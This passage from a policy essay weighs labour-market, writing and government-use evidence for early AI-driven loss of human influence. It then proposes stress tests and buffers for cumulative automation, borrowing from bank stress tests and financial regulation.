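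A low share of income doesn't always mean that workers have little influence. In 1935 Congress created Social Security and gave many private-sector workers a legal right to form unions, although US employees received 50.6% of national income that year, slightly less than in 2025. Union membership is probably a better guide to workers' bargaining power. It fell from about 20% of US employees in 1983 to about 10% in 2024, and most of that decline came before generative AI.

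Tax records give some idea of how much the state depends on people. According to the Congressional Budget Office, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, and corporate income tax supplied about 11%. The US government was therefore far from relying on AI companies for revenue the way some governments rely on oil. However, the 84% includes taxes on dividends and capital gains, so it could stay high even if income moved from workers to shareholders.

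### Missing office jobs

Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million expected if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers are mostly choosing not to hire people rather than laying them off.

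The size of this gap depends heavily on the growth rate one expects. If underlying growth after 2019 was 0.3 percentage points a year slower than before, perhaps because more people were retiring, the expected total after seven years would be about 700,000 lower, and almost half of the gap would disappear. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

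Entry-level hiring is a better indicator. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the whole economy, the share hardly changed. AI may be doing work that employers used to give to beginners, but employers may also be redefining the jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, reports that companies now ask entry-level applicants for things that young people can't offer.

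Figures on layoffs are harder to interpret. US employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them to AI, according to a Taiwanese news report by 方 (2026), *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*. That is more than twice the number they attributed to AI in all of 2025. In October, however, they attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI, the lowest number of any month in the year. These figures reflect the reasons employers chose to give. Some employers may cite AI when they had simply hired too many people, while others may avoid mentioning it for fear of bad publicity.

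Researchers can better isolate AI's effect by comparing occupations more and less exposed to it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this with US payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for problems that affected whole companies. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes a Stanford study from August 2026 that also found young workers in exposed occupations lagging behind their peers, largely because of weaker hiring. The researchers called their results early and descriptive, not proof that AI was the cause.

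Other research has found little effect. The same article cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment, and an International Labour Organization review, which concluded that large-scale displacement was still limited. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. They found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. But their data ended in 2024, and today's systems can do far more.

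These results don't necessarily conflict. Suppose young people in exposed occupations hold 2% of all jobs, and 13% of those jobs disappear. Total employment falls by only 0.26%, which would be very hard to see in national statistics but could be disastrous for people leaving university. There are signs of a similar pattern outside the US. Goldman Sachs found that jobs had grown more slowly since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the US, according to a South Korean report by 이 (2026), *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다*.

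Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a November speech that there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" so far, and that AI was increasing demand in some sectors (quoted in IANS's *US*, 2026). But he also saw signs that AI was replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers.

All of these studies measure work rather than influence. Weak hiring of beginners could still affect influence later, because today's beginners would normally become the experienced staff of the 2040s. An organisation that stops training them may eventually have nobody who could take the work back from AI.

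### Call centres

Call centres are a useful test because AI can already answer many customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarterly headcount readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. This makes a general economic slowdown a less likely explanation.

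In the Philippines, however, the contact-centre industry is growing. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports an industry association's figure of 1.68 million workers in contact centres and related business services, up about 4%, or roughly 60,000 people. In Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, the economist Torsten Slok argues that AI is helping the industry expand. An earlier study, which may help explain this, found that AI assistance let customer-support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour, with the least experienced gaining most. Such gains can make service cheaper and attract new clients, but they also mean that fewer people can handle the same number of calls.

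Both trends can be real. If a country with a tenth of the world's call-centre jobs grew by 4% while the world total fell by 5%, employment everywhere else would fall by 6%. Companies may be moving some of the remaining jobs to cheaper countries while automating others. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that even in the Philippines, employment growth is slowing while export revenue keeps rising. The wider outsourcing industry has also cut its best-case employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million, though the old target may have been too optimistic.

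Revelio also looked at what jobs former call-centre workers in middle-income countries take. Of those who change jobs, only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These people have probably lost some bargaining power with employers, but the figures don't cover what they can achieve together, for example through a union.

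### Who does the work and who decides?

Figures on delegation come closer to measuring influence, because they can show who makes decisions as well as who does the work, but most cover only the work. According to 方's report, 17% to 20% of US companies were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026. But a company counts as a user whether it uses AI to edit emails or to decide whom to hire.

AI companies' figures on their own code have a similar limitation, because how much code engineers write may not reflect how much say they have in what to build. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Leading AI companies have delegated much more coding to AI since then.

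Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, distinguishes handing Claude a task from working on it with Claude. The share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% between December 2024 and August 2025. By November 2025, collaboration again made up just over half of conversations. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegated more, with about 77% of their use in August 2025 classed as automation. These figures don't measure the importance of what is delegated, since a company can hand over a thousand translations without giving up any important decision.

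The clearest evidence about changing roles comes from an April 2026 report by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on more than 20 companies in four groups of industries, which EconoTimes describes in *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*. In the AI applications the researchers examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, but the researchers found no consistent change in the skills workers needed.

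This could either raise or lower workers' influence, so time spent supervising is a poor measure of it. Suppose a factory replaces ten machine operators with one supervisor. If she refuses to work, all ten machines may stop, so she may have more bargaining power than any of the operators had. But the factory can also pay one person well, or replace her, more easily than it could ten. She may also be a supervisor in name only. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn in a position paper, summarised in the same article, that people who constantly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention and gradually lose the skills to supervise it.

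### Text written by AI

Researchers can estimate how much text AI writes more easily than how much of it people read. Graphite, a marketing company, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of the new ones. It also found that Google's search results mostly led to articles by people. AI's share of this part of culture is therefore probably much smaller when measured by readers than by articles.

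The proportion is smaller in newspapers. Jenna Russell and colleagues checked 186,000 articles from US newspapers in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) and estimated that about 9% were at least partly written by AI. Of 100 of these articles that they examined by hand, only five disclosed the use of AI.

Institutions also use AI to write to the public. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 24% of the text in corporate press releases and 14% in United Nations press releases. People use AI to write to institutions too, and the estimate for consumers' complaints about financial companies was about 18%. AI may help someone who struggles with formal English to be taken more seriously, so more AI text could even mean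 that people have more influence. The study did not measure whether anyone acted on the complaints.

### AI in legislation, courts and administration

Data on governments' use of AI are mostly counts of tools. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. These counts give a program that summarises meetings the same weight as one that helps decide who receives a benefit.

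UNESCO surveyed judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other legal staff in 96 countries and reported in 2024 that 44% had used AI tools for work. Only 9% said their organisation had given them guidelines or training. In 2025 two US federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft court orders containing serious errors. Both judges withdrew the orders after lawyers objected.

AI has also written at least one law. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a measure on stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. He had chosen the subject and his colleagues could have voted against it, so although AI replaced a drafter, there is little sign that it took power from the councillors.

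Figures from an older case in Michigan come closer to measuring people's influence. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system, much simpler than today's AI, that could accuse people of fraud without any official reviewing the case. The state later examined more than 22,000 of these automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. Thousands of people had valid objections but for a long time couldn't get the agency to act on them. Lawsuits and public pressure eventually helped change the system, so these people hadn't lost their influence permanently. Similar records for today's AI systems would be much more useful than another count of tools.

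### Early disempowerment or ordinary change?

New technology has often destroyed jobs, shifted income between groups and turned operators into supervisors. Early disempowerment would look much the same. But institutions would also respond less to the people they no longer needed, and few of the current figures could show this.

| Finding | What it measures | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lower share of income for US employees | Income | Both, though most of the fall came before generative AI |
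| Fewer young people in exposed occupations | Work | Both |
| Little effect on employment overall | Work | Ordinary change, or a very early stage of disempowerment |
| Fewer call-centre jobs worldwide | Work | Both |
| More call-centre jobs in the Philippines | Work | Ordinary change |
| Workers moving into supervision | Work and perhaps authority | Both |
| More text written by AI | Production of culture | Both |
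| Michigan's false fraud findings | Influence | Early disempowerment while they lasted, ordinary change once people had them corrected |

Strikes over automation are another direct test of influence. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the US East and Gulf coasts for three days. They won a pay rise of 62% over six years, and the contract they agreed in 2025 also limited automation. Unlike the crane drivers in the invented port, they acted while employers still couldn't run the docks without them. This is one case with an unusually strong union, but it fits ordinary change much better than early disempowerment. Call-centre workers have less power to stop trade, but some US politicians from both parties support a bill that would discourage companies from moving call-centre jobs abroad.

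## How would a stress test for cumulative automation work?

A stress test for cumulative automation would assume that AI had taken over much more work in many institutions at once, then test what people could still do if they needed to object or take over. Current figures on jobs and pay can't show this, because they describe an economy that still depends on most people's work. No government appears to have run such a test, but bank supervisors have long experience with stress tests, including some embarrassing failures.

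### The 2009 bank test

In February 2009, US supervisors began testing the country's 19 largest banks, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. All 19 had ended 2008 with more capital than the rules required, but the public no longer had much confidence in them. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) explains how the test worked.

The supervisors started with a scenario in which the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, house prices fell by 22% that year and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. They used the errors in past forecasts to estimate that the chance of such high unemployment was about 10%. They meant the scenario to be severe but plausible, not the worst case. It was too mild in one respect, since unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, compared with 8.9% in the scenario.

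The next step, transmission, was to work out how a recession would affect the banks. Supervisors gave the banks likely loss rates for each kind of loan, such as 18% to 20% over two years for credit cards. A bank could use different rates if it had evidence for them. More than 150 supervisors, analysts and economists then compared the banks' estimates with their own.

A second Federal Reserve paper, also titled *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), reported the resulting estimate that the 19 banks would together lose about $600 billion. They would lose 9.1% of the value of their loans in two years, a higher rate than in the 1930s.

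To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with capital above 6% of its risk-weighted assets. Its common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, had to be above 4% of those assets. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 and common equity of 8. In the scenario it loses 9 and earns 4, which leaves common equity of 3, so it needs to raise at least 1 more.

Ten banks fell short, by $185 billion in total, although asset sales and higher income had reduced this to $75 billion by May. Each of these banks had 30 days to write a plan for raising capital and six months to carry it out, and the Treasury offered money to those that couldn't find private investors. The supervisors also published every bank's results, which they would normally have kept confidential.

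All the banks faced the same scenario, but the supervisors calculated each bank's losses separately. The test could show that ten banks would need capital at the same time, but not what would happen to prices if they all sold assets to raise it.

### Letting participants react to one another

The Bank of England (2024) tried to fill this gap with a "system-wide exploratory scenario". About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds. In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis causes two weeks of market turmoil and a hedge fund defaults. The firms told the Bank how this would affect them and what they would do. The Bank held several rounds to study how the firms' reactions would feed back on one another.

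Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Finds Non-Bank Financial Firms Pose Wider Risks in Crisis* (2024) reports that non-bank financial firms had to meet collateral demands of about £94 billion. Many expected to borrow more from banks against government bonds, but the banks generally didn't intend to lend more. Firms that needed cash then tried to sell corporate bonds faster than anyone would buy them.

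The conflict between the firms' plans is probably the most useful finding for studying automation. A reviewer could have approved both a fund's plan to borrow and a bank's plan not to lend, because each is sensible on its own, but the two can't both work.

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, doubted that anyone could reliably combine firms' stated reactions. Firms have reasons to misreport what they would do, and their models may be wrong. The Bank accepts that a different shock would have led to different outcomes. The exercise is therefore better evidence that the firms' plans conflicted than it is evidence of how far prices would fall.

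### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works backward to the scenarios that would lead to it. Engineers often look for a structure's breaking point, but Borio and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this for a whole financial system. One advantage is that nobody needs to agree in advance on which scenarios are plausible. The method also helps check the model, since a model in which the system fails only under absurd conditions is probably wrong.

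In the earlier example, people have five independent channels for stopping a harmful policy, each with a 50% chance of success. Someone running a reverse test would ask what could make people fail more often than they succeed. If automation cuts each channel's chance to 10%, one channel at a time, people still succeed 67% of the time after four cuts, and only the fifth takes them below half. But if all five channels come to rely on one AI system, so that they succeed or fail together, a single change to that system could cut people's chance of success to 10%. An assessor who considered the channels one at a time might never think of this.

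### A poor record as a warning

Stress tests gave almost no warning of the 2008 crisis. Borio and colleagues knew of no system-wide stress test that had identified the build-up of risk. In August 2008, the International Monetary Fund wrote of Iceland that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". Iceland's three largest banks collapsed that October. Alfaro and Drehmann (2009) similarly concluded in *Macro stress tests and crises* that few if any tests had found serious weaknesses.

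One reason is that the models left out most of the feedback between firms, or made it too weak. They also relied on data from mostly calm years. The scenarios typically began with a severe recession or a property crash, but a fairly ordinary shock can bring down a fragile system. In 43 past banking crises across 30 countries, the crisis usually began before output had fallen much.

New products were a particular problem because nobody had data on how they behaved in a crisis. Borio and colleagues reconstructed a typical test, which treated securities backed by loans like corporate bonds with the same credit rating. They assumed the highest default rates ever recorded for such bonds, and price falls three times as large as in the worst year since 1990. The actual outcome was much worse for all but the top-rated securities.

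A better test might not have helped, because few people would have believed it. One measure of stress in lending between banks, usually 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, rose above 3 points during the crisis. In 2006, an analyst who assumed such a rise would have had trouble being taken seriously. The reassuring results of the tests that were actually run made policymakers more complacent.

In *Macroprudential frameworks*, Borio (2014) called stress tests "woefully deficient" as early warnings. He thinks they work much better once a crisis has begun, as in 2009, when the weak points are visible and people are willing to act.

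This is awkward for automation because people might be unable to do much about a loss of influence by the time it became obvious. AI is also the kind of innovation that has no history to learn from. Both problems are reasons to rely on modelling as little as possible. For example, a government can switch off a tax office's AI for a week to find out whether the office can work without it.

### From banks to automation

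The five steps of the 2009 test have rough equivalents for automation.

| Step | Bank test of 2009 | Test for cumulative automation |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A deep recession | AI takes over most office work in several institutions, then a conflict or breakdown occurs |
| Transmission | Borrowers default, so banks lose money | Each institution can rely less on people in the others |
| Losses | Dollars | Work that people can't resume, decisions they can't reverse, leverage they no longer have |
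| Threshold | Minimum capital | Minimum abilities that people must keep |
| Consequence | Raise capital within six months | Restore the missing abilities |

The scenario needs to include both the spread of AI, which may take years and cause no visible trouble, and an event in which people need their influence, such as an order that officials ought to refuse. Without such an event, a test of the invented city would show four offices working efficiently and reveal no problem.

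Transmission is the hardest step to model and the best reason to copy the Bank of England's rounds. In the first round, each institution would say how it would respond and whose help it would need. The organisers would then compare the answers and might find, for example, that the tax office and the bank each planned to borrow staff from the other. In the second round, the institutions would respond again, knowing that this help wasn't available.

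Losses from automation are harder to add up than losses in banking. A dollar lost on mortgages equals a dollar lost on credit cards, but nobody knows how many reversible decisions are worth one effective strike. The results should therefore stay separate, like the indicators proposed earlier. There may also be no general reserve. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the risks from AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital, which can absorb losses from almost any source.

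### The closest existing work

Economists have made the most progress on scenarios. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could change growth, wages and employment in the United States by 2030. The figures below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Share of tasks using AI in 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment in 2030 |
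|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Little changed |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five workers in cognitive jobs is unemployed. The researchers also surveyed US adults, whose median answers fit the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* has an interactive version of the model where anyone can enter different assumptions. The model covers the first two steps of a stress test reasonably well. Because its results are economic, it can estimate how many clerks lose their jobs but not whether the remaining clerks could refuse an unlawful order.

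Anthropic has also linked policy measures to three levels of unemployment, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. This resembles the way a bank stress test attaches consequences to thresholds, except that unemployment is the only trigger.

Among governments and central banks, the Bank of England seems to have done the most. In January 2026, a British parliamentary committee called for AI-specific stress tests of the financial sector (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). In March, Bloomberg reported that the Bank planned to war-game an AI shock, partly because of fears about mass job losses (*Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock Amid Job Loss*, 2026). In April, Breeden, a deputy governor, told the committee that the Bank was analysing a range of AI scenarios and simulating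 whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell at once (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) set out a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits, and US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, no more than in earlier tests that British banks survived. The Bank left effects on the labour market to later work. A test for cumulative automation would need to examine the opposite danger, in which AI works as well as investors hope.

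Drills for losing an AI supplier are less developed. Since 2024 British authorities have had rules for overseeing "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury had not designated any by April 2026, but Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that a minister expected the first designations that year. Breeden mentions work to include AI in cyber and operational tests, but no drill in which banks must operate without an AI supplier.

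Accidents provide some evidence instead. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. Some hospitals switched to paper records, which they could do partly because their staff still knew how to use them.

### Three proposed tests

The three tests below are also original proposals and have not been tried as a set. They turn three of the four earlier indicators into exercises. They cover three things people might need to do in a conflict with an automated institution: run it themselves, correct it, or stop it.

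**Can people resume the function without AI?** An inspector would arrive unannounced and have staff work without AI for a week. Staff could pass with lower output than normal if they kept up with urgent work. Suppose a benefits office usually decides 10,000 claims a week, 2,000 of them urgent. A team that can decide 3,000 by hand could pass if it handles the urgent ones first, but a team that can decide only 1,000 would fail because it would leave urgent claims undecided.

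Switching off a live system could delay payments to people who need them. A safer version would give staff copies of real claims while the AI continued to process the originals. This would test their skills but not whether they could obtain the records or cope with angry callers, so a small live drill would also be sensible. Some offices should also hold drills on the same day, in case they are all counting on the same reserve staff.

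**Can people get automated decisions reversed?** With the agency's permission, auditors would plant wrong decisions in test cases and appeal them as ordinary applicants would. They would record how many appeals succeeded and how long each took.

An appeals office can handle individual cases well and still fail when too many arrive at once. Suppose its staff can review 200 appeals a week and normally receive 150, which leaves room for 50 more. If a faulty update produced 20,000 wrong decisions, the office would need 400 weeks, or almost eight years, to correct them all. Michigan's unemployment agency had a problem of about this size. The test should include a surge in appeals and check whether officials can suspend the system or overturn a whole class of decisions at once.

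Elected representatives must also be able to change the rules that the system applies. Auditors could ask a council to adopt a small change and then measure how long the change takes to affect decisions. A council might discover that its contract lets only the supplier make changes.

**What leverage remains if people withhold their labour?** The organisers would have to estimate this, because nobody should order a strike as a drill. They would combine records of past strikes and absences with an exercise in which unions and employers play out a dispute.

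Suppose meeting dockworkers' demands would cost a port 100 million. Before automation, a strike costs the port 8 million a day, so after 13 days it has lost more than it would have by agreeing. The union can support its members for 30 days, so the threat is credible. After automation, a strike costs only 2 million a day. The port can now hold out for 50 days, but the union still runs out of money after 30. The workers have the same legal right to strike, but striking gives them much less bargaining power.

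This test is the least reliable of the three, since employers and unions both have reasons to bluff. It also leaves out people who have no work to withhold, such as pensioners and workers AI has already replaced. But it's the only one that measures whether an institution has a practical reason to listen.

### A fiscal example

People who pay taxes on their work have similar leverage over the government. Suppose a government raises 100 in revenue, of which 65 comes from taxes on work. AI then reduces labour income by 20%, so these taxes bring in only 52. The lost income goes to owners of capital, who are taxed at half the rate, so the government recovers 6.5 of the missing 13. It also spends 6 more to support people who lost income.

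change in the budget = −13 + 6.5 − 6 = −12.5

share of revenue from work = 52 ÷ 93.5 = 55.6%

A finance ministry would worry about the first number and could fix it, for example by raising another 12.5 from capital. Total revenue would then be 106, and the budget would be back where it started. But work would now supply only 49.1% of revenue, so closing the gap this way makes the second number worse.

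The second number matters because it affects how much the government loses if people stop cooperating. At first, if a tenth of workers strike or emigrate, the government loses 6.5% of its revenue. Once it has closed the gap by taxing capital, the same loss of workers reduces its revenue by 4.9%. The government then has somewhat less reason to keep workers satisfied, as in states that rely on oil revenue.

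The change looks more serious when measured by what the government could afford without taxing work. Suppose its core functions, such as the police, the army and the courts, cost 40. Its revenue from sources other than taxes on work rises from 35 before the shock to 41.5 after it, so it no longer needs to tax work to pay for these functions.

Faster growth could remove the budget problem. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60% to about 45%, but total labour income hardly changes because GDP is about a third larger. In the fiscal example, taxes on work would still bring in 65. The extra GDP would go to capital, and taxing it at half the rate on work would bring in about 17.6 more.

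| Case | Change in the budget | Share of revenue from work | Revenue from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | – | 65% | 35 |
| Labour income falls by 20% | −12.5 | 55.6% | 41.5 |
| The same, with the gap closed by taxing capital | 0 | 49.1% | 54 |
| Extreme growth scenario | +11.6 | 55.3% | 52.6 |

The first shock and the growth scenario have almost the same effect on the share of revenue from work, although the shock leaves a large budget deficit and the growth scenario leaves a comfortable surplus. A test that measured only whether the government could pay its bills would give opposite results for the two.

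These figures are invented, and the calculation is crude. It ignores sales taxes, which also depend partly on wages. The fiscal result is most worrying when the police and the army also do badly in the other tests, because the government then no longer needs people to pay for its forces or to staff them.

### Who would supply the data, and what would count as failing?

In 2009 the banks supplied detailed data because their supervisors could demand it. No single body has similar powers over tax offices, newspapers, ports and police forces. A government could give its national audit office the right to inspect public bodies, but inspecting private companies would probably require separate laws. The results of military drills would have to be reported in secret, perhaps to a parliamentary committee.

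Much of the other data already exists. Tax authorities know how much revenue comes from wages, courts and ombudsmen keep records of appeals, labour ministries count strikes, and central banks track employment. *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major, 2026) describes a simple tool at the Reserve Bank of Australia for tracking the groups where AI may have its first visible effects, including young workers and graduates. AI suppliers could disclose which essential services depend on each of their models.

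The organisers should also make their own estimates, as the supervisors did in 2009. Borio and colleagues warn against starting a test in order to show that things aren't as bad as people think.

The pass criteria for a single function can be fairly concrete. Staff must be able to handle urgent cases without AI, appeals must succeed before the harm becomes permanent, and a strike must be hard for the employer to ignore. Failing one test might be acceptable. For example, few people would mind if a library catalogue couldn't run without AI, as long as the council could still replace the system. It would be much harder to justify an essential function failing all three.

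It matters whether the organisers express these requirements as amounts or ratios. Borio and colleagues prefer capital targets set as an amount of money, because a bank can improve its capital ratio by lending less. Similarly, a town required to keep a certain ratio of trained clerks to essential work could comply by deciding that less of its work is essential. A requirement to keep a fixed number of trained clerks, such as 100, would prevent this.

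There is no obvious pass mark for a whole country. One option is to run the same scenario for all essential functions together and count how many fail at once. The country would fail if people could no longer block a clearly unlawful order, such as an instruction to ignore an election result, anywhere between the leader who gives it and the people or machines that carry it out. This standard is narrow, but it doesn't require quantifying a nation's influence.

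Borio and colleagues worry that frequent tests will cause fatigue if little changes between them, which is likely when the process being tested takes decades. Organisers could run small drills every year and a full exercise every few years, or sooner if indicators worsen. They should describe a pass narrowly, for example as "these nine offices could work without AI for a week in 2027", so that nobody mistakes it for proof that the whole system is safe.

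## Which regulatory tools carry over from finance, and where does the comparison fail?

Some tools from financial regulation are worth adopting for AI, especially reserves that grow as automation spreads and a body that monitors the whole system. These tools would probably do more to help people recover lost influence than to slow automation. The comparison is weakest on measurement, because nobody can audit influence the way an accountant audits a bank, and on timing, because automation may never reverse. No power that the European Commission holds, or that the US Congress was considering in December 2026, clearly lets a government act on a finding about AI's total effect.

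### Four tools and their record

Basel III, the set of bank rules that regulators agreed after 2008, includes a countercyclical buffer. This is extra capital that banks must hold against their lending in a country when credit there grows unusually fast. The starting point is the credit-to-GDP gap. The buffer begins at a gap of 2 percentage points and reaches its usual maximum, 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, at 10 points. Between the two,

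buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%, though national authorities can choose a different figure. Even a bank that has done nothing wrong must comply, because the finding concerns the country's lending as a whole. None of the AI schemes compared earlier works like this.

In 2014 Borio warned against expecting too much from such tools. Large enough buffers can help banks survive a bust, but he thought they did little to restrain the boom. Switzerland had recently activated its buffer, with little apparent effect on the price or amount of lending. Limits on how much people could borrow relative to their income worked somewhat better. He blamed the tools' limited effect mainly on regulatory arbitrage, in which lending moves to wherever the rules are weakest.

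The buffers had a larger trial in March 2020, when the Bank of England cut its buffer rate from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending during the pandemic. The banks did keep lending, but the government was also guaranteeing many of the loans. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero, so it had nothing to release.

A similar buffer for automation could consist of trained people. Each of the ten towns needs 100 clerks to run its tax office by hand. A rule could make every automated office keep 10 trained clerks for each office in the region that has automated. The first office to automate would keep 10 clerks, and once five had automated, each would keep 50. The first and last towns would face the same requirement, which avoids the unfairness of refusing whoever applies last.

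The drawback is cost, because once all ten towns had automated, each would have to keep 100 clerks and automation would save no wages. If each town instead had to keep 3 clerks for every automated office in the region, it would end up with 30. The region would then have 300 clerks, enough to run three offices at once, and each town would still save 70% of the wages, which is plenty of reason to automate.

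A foreign bank must meet the buffer set by the country where it lends, and its home regulator can demand more but not less. Borio praises this feature of the bank buffer, and it would be worth copying. A company that runs a town's tax system from abroad could similarly be required to meet the staffing rule that applies in the town.

Financial regulators also place extra duties on firms whose failure would do the most damage. Under Basel III, about 30 global banks must hold additional capital of 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. This makes sense, but firms adjust their behavior to how they are measured. In 2019 economists at the European Central Bank found that some of these banks cut back certain activities at the end of the year, when regulators calculate the scores that determine this requirement.

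The US Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate companies that aren't banks for stricter supervision. It designated four, and by the end of 2018 none was still designated. GE Capital lost its designation by selling most of its lending business, which is arguably a success, while the insurer MetLife had its designation overturned in court. For automation, the equivalent would be extra duties for any supplier whose models run many essential functions. Britain's rules for critical third parties are similar, but they apply only in finance.

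Large banks must also write resolution plans, or "living wills", for how authorities could wind them down without a public rescue. In 2014 Borio described these plans as unfinished. In 2017 European authorities sold the failing Banco Popular to Santander overnight for one euro, without using taxpayers' money. But when Credit Suisse got into trouble in 2023, the Swiss government set aside the prepared plan and used emergency law to arrange a takeover by UBS. A plan for an automated office would cover how to replace its supplier or return the work to people. Credit Suisse's case suggests officials may not trust even a finished plan in a crisis, which is a reason to hold drills.

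Governments also gave certain bodies the job of watching the whole financial system, but the powers of these bodies differ. Britain's Financial Policy Committee can direct other regulators, whereas the European Systemic Risk Board can only issue warnings and recommendations. In *Towards a new Architecture for Financial Stability*, Garicano and Lastra (2009) favoured a systemic supervisor that leaves routine work to other supervisors but has direct authority over them in exceptional cases.

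A watchdog also needs data. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) write in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that nobody had collected the data needed to see the dangers of 2008, and that the law often prevented authorities from combining the data they did have. Information about automation is at least as scattered. Even a well-informed watchdog may hesitate to end a boom. Borio thought this more likely where finance ministries have a leading role, as they often do. In Switzerland, the bank supervisor openly opposed the central bank's proposal to activate the buffer.

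### When everyone follows the same good rule

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics argues in *The paradox of perfect supervision* that closer supervision can make finance more fragile. He explains that most banks now use standard Basel III models, so they see the same risks in the same assets and, like the ten banks in the earlier example, all sell together in a crisis. Supervision also draws attention to what is easy to measure, so the worst dangers tend to grow elsewhere. He would use licensing and lighter rules for smaller firms to encourage different kinds of bank.

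The mechanism is plausible, and it fits Beale and colleagues' model of banks that diversify in the same way. But the column does not estimate how much supervision has increased fragility, or whether the increase outweighs the benefit of larger buffers. Lighter rules can carry risks too. Silicon Valley Bank had benefited from looser US requirements for medium-sized banks before it failed in 2023.

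*Supranational supervision* provides some evidence on what a more uniform approach gains and loses. It studied the euro area's shift to a central supervisor for banks. Local supervisors had treated larger banks more leniently, and the central one removed this bias. However, banks' risk models became less informative.

A strict approval process for AI could push every tax office towards the same few models. Danielsson and Uthemann expect something similar in finance even without such a process, because few organisations can afford to build leading AI systems. They call the result a "risk monoculture". A government that sets standards for automated offices should therefore check whether the offices can still choose different suppliers and ways of working.

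They think AI-driven market panics could unfold within minutes, too fast for officials to respond, and suggest that central banks consider emergency lending that starts automatically when markets cross set thresholds. This might well prevent a crash, but it would also take another important decision away from people.

### Mehta's scheme for AI laboratories

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a machine-learning conference paper, is the most detailed attempt to apply these tools to AI. It covers AI systems that leading developers use internally for research, testing and production. These systems are often more capable than the versions the public can use, and fewer rules apply to them.

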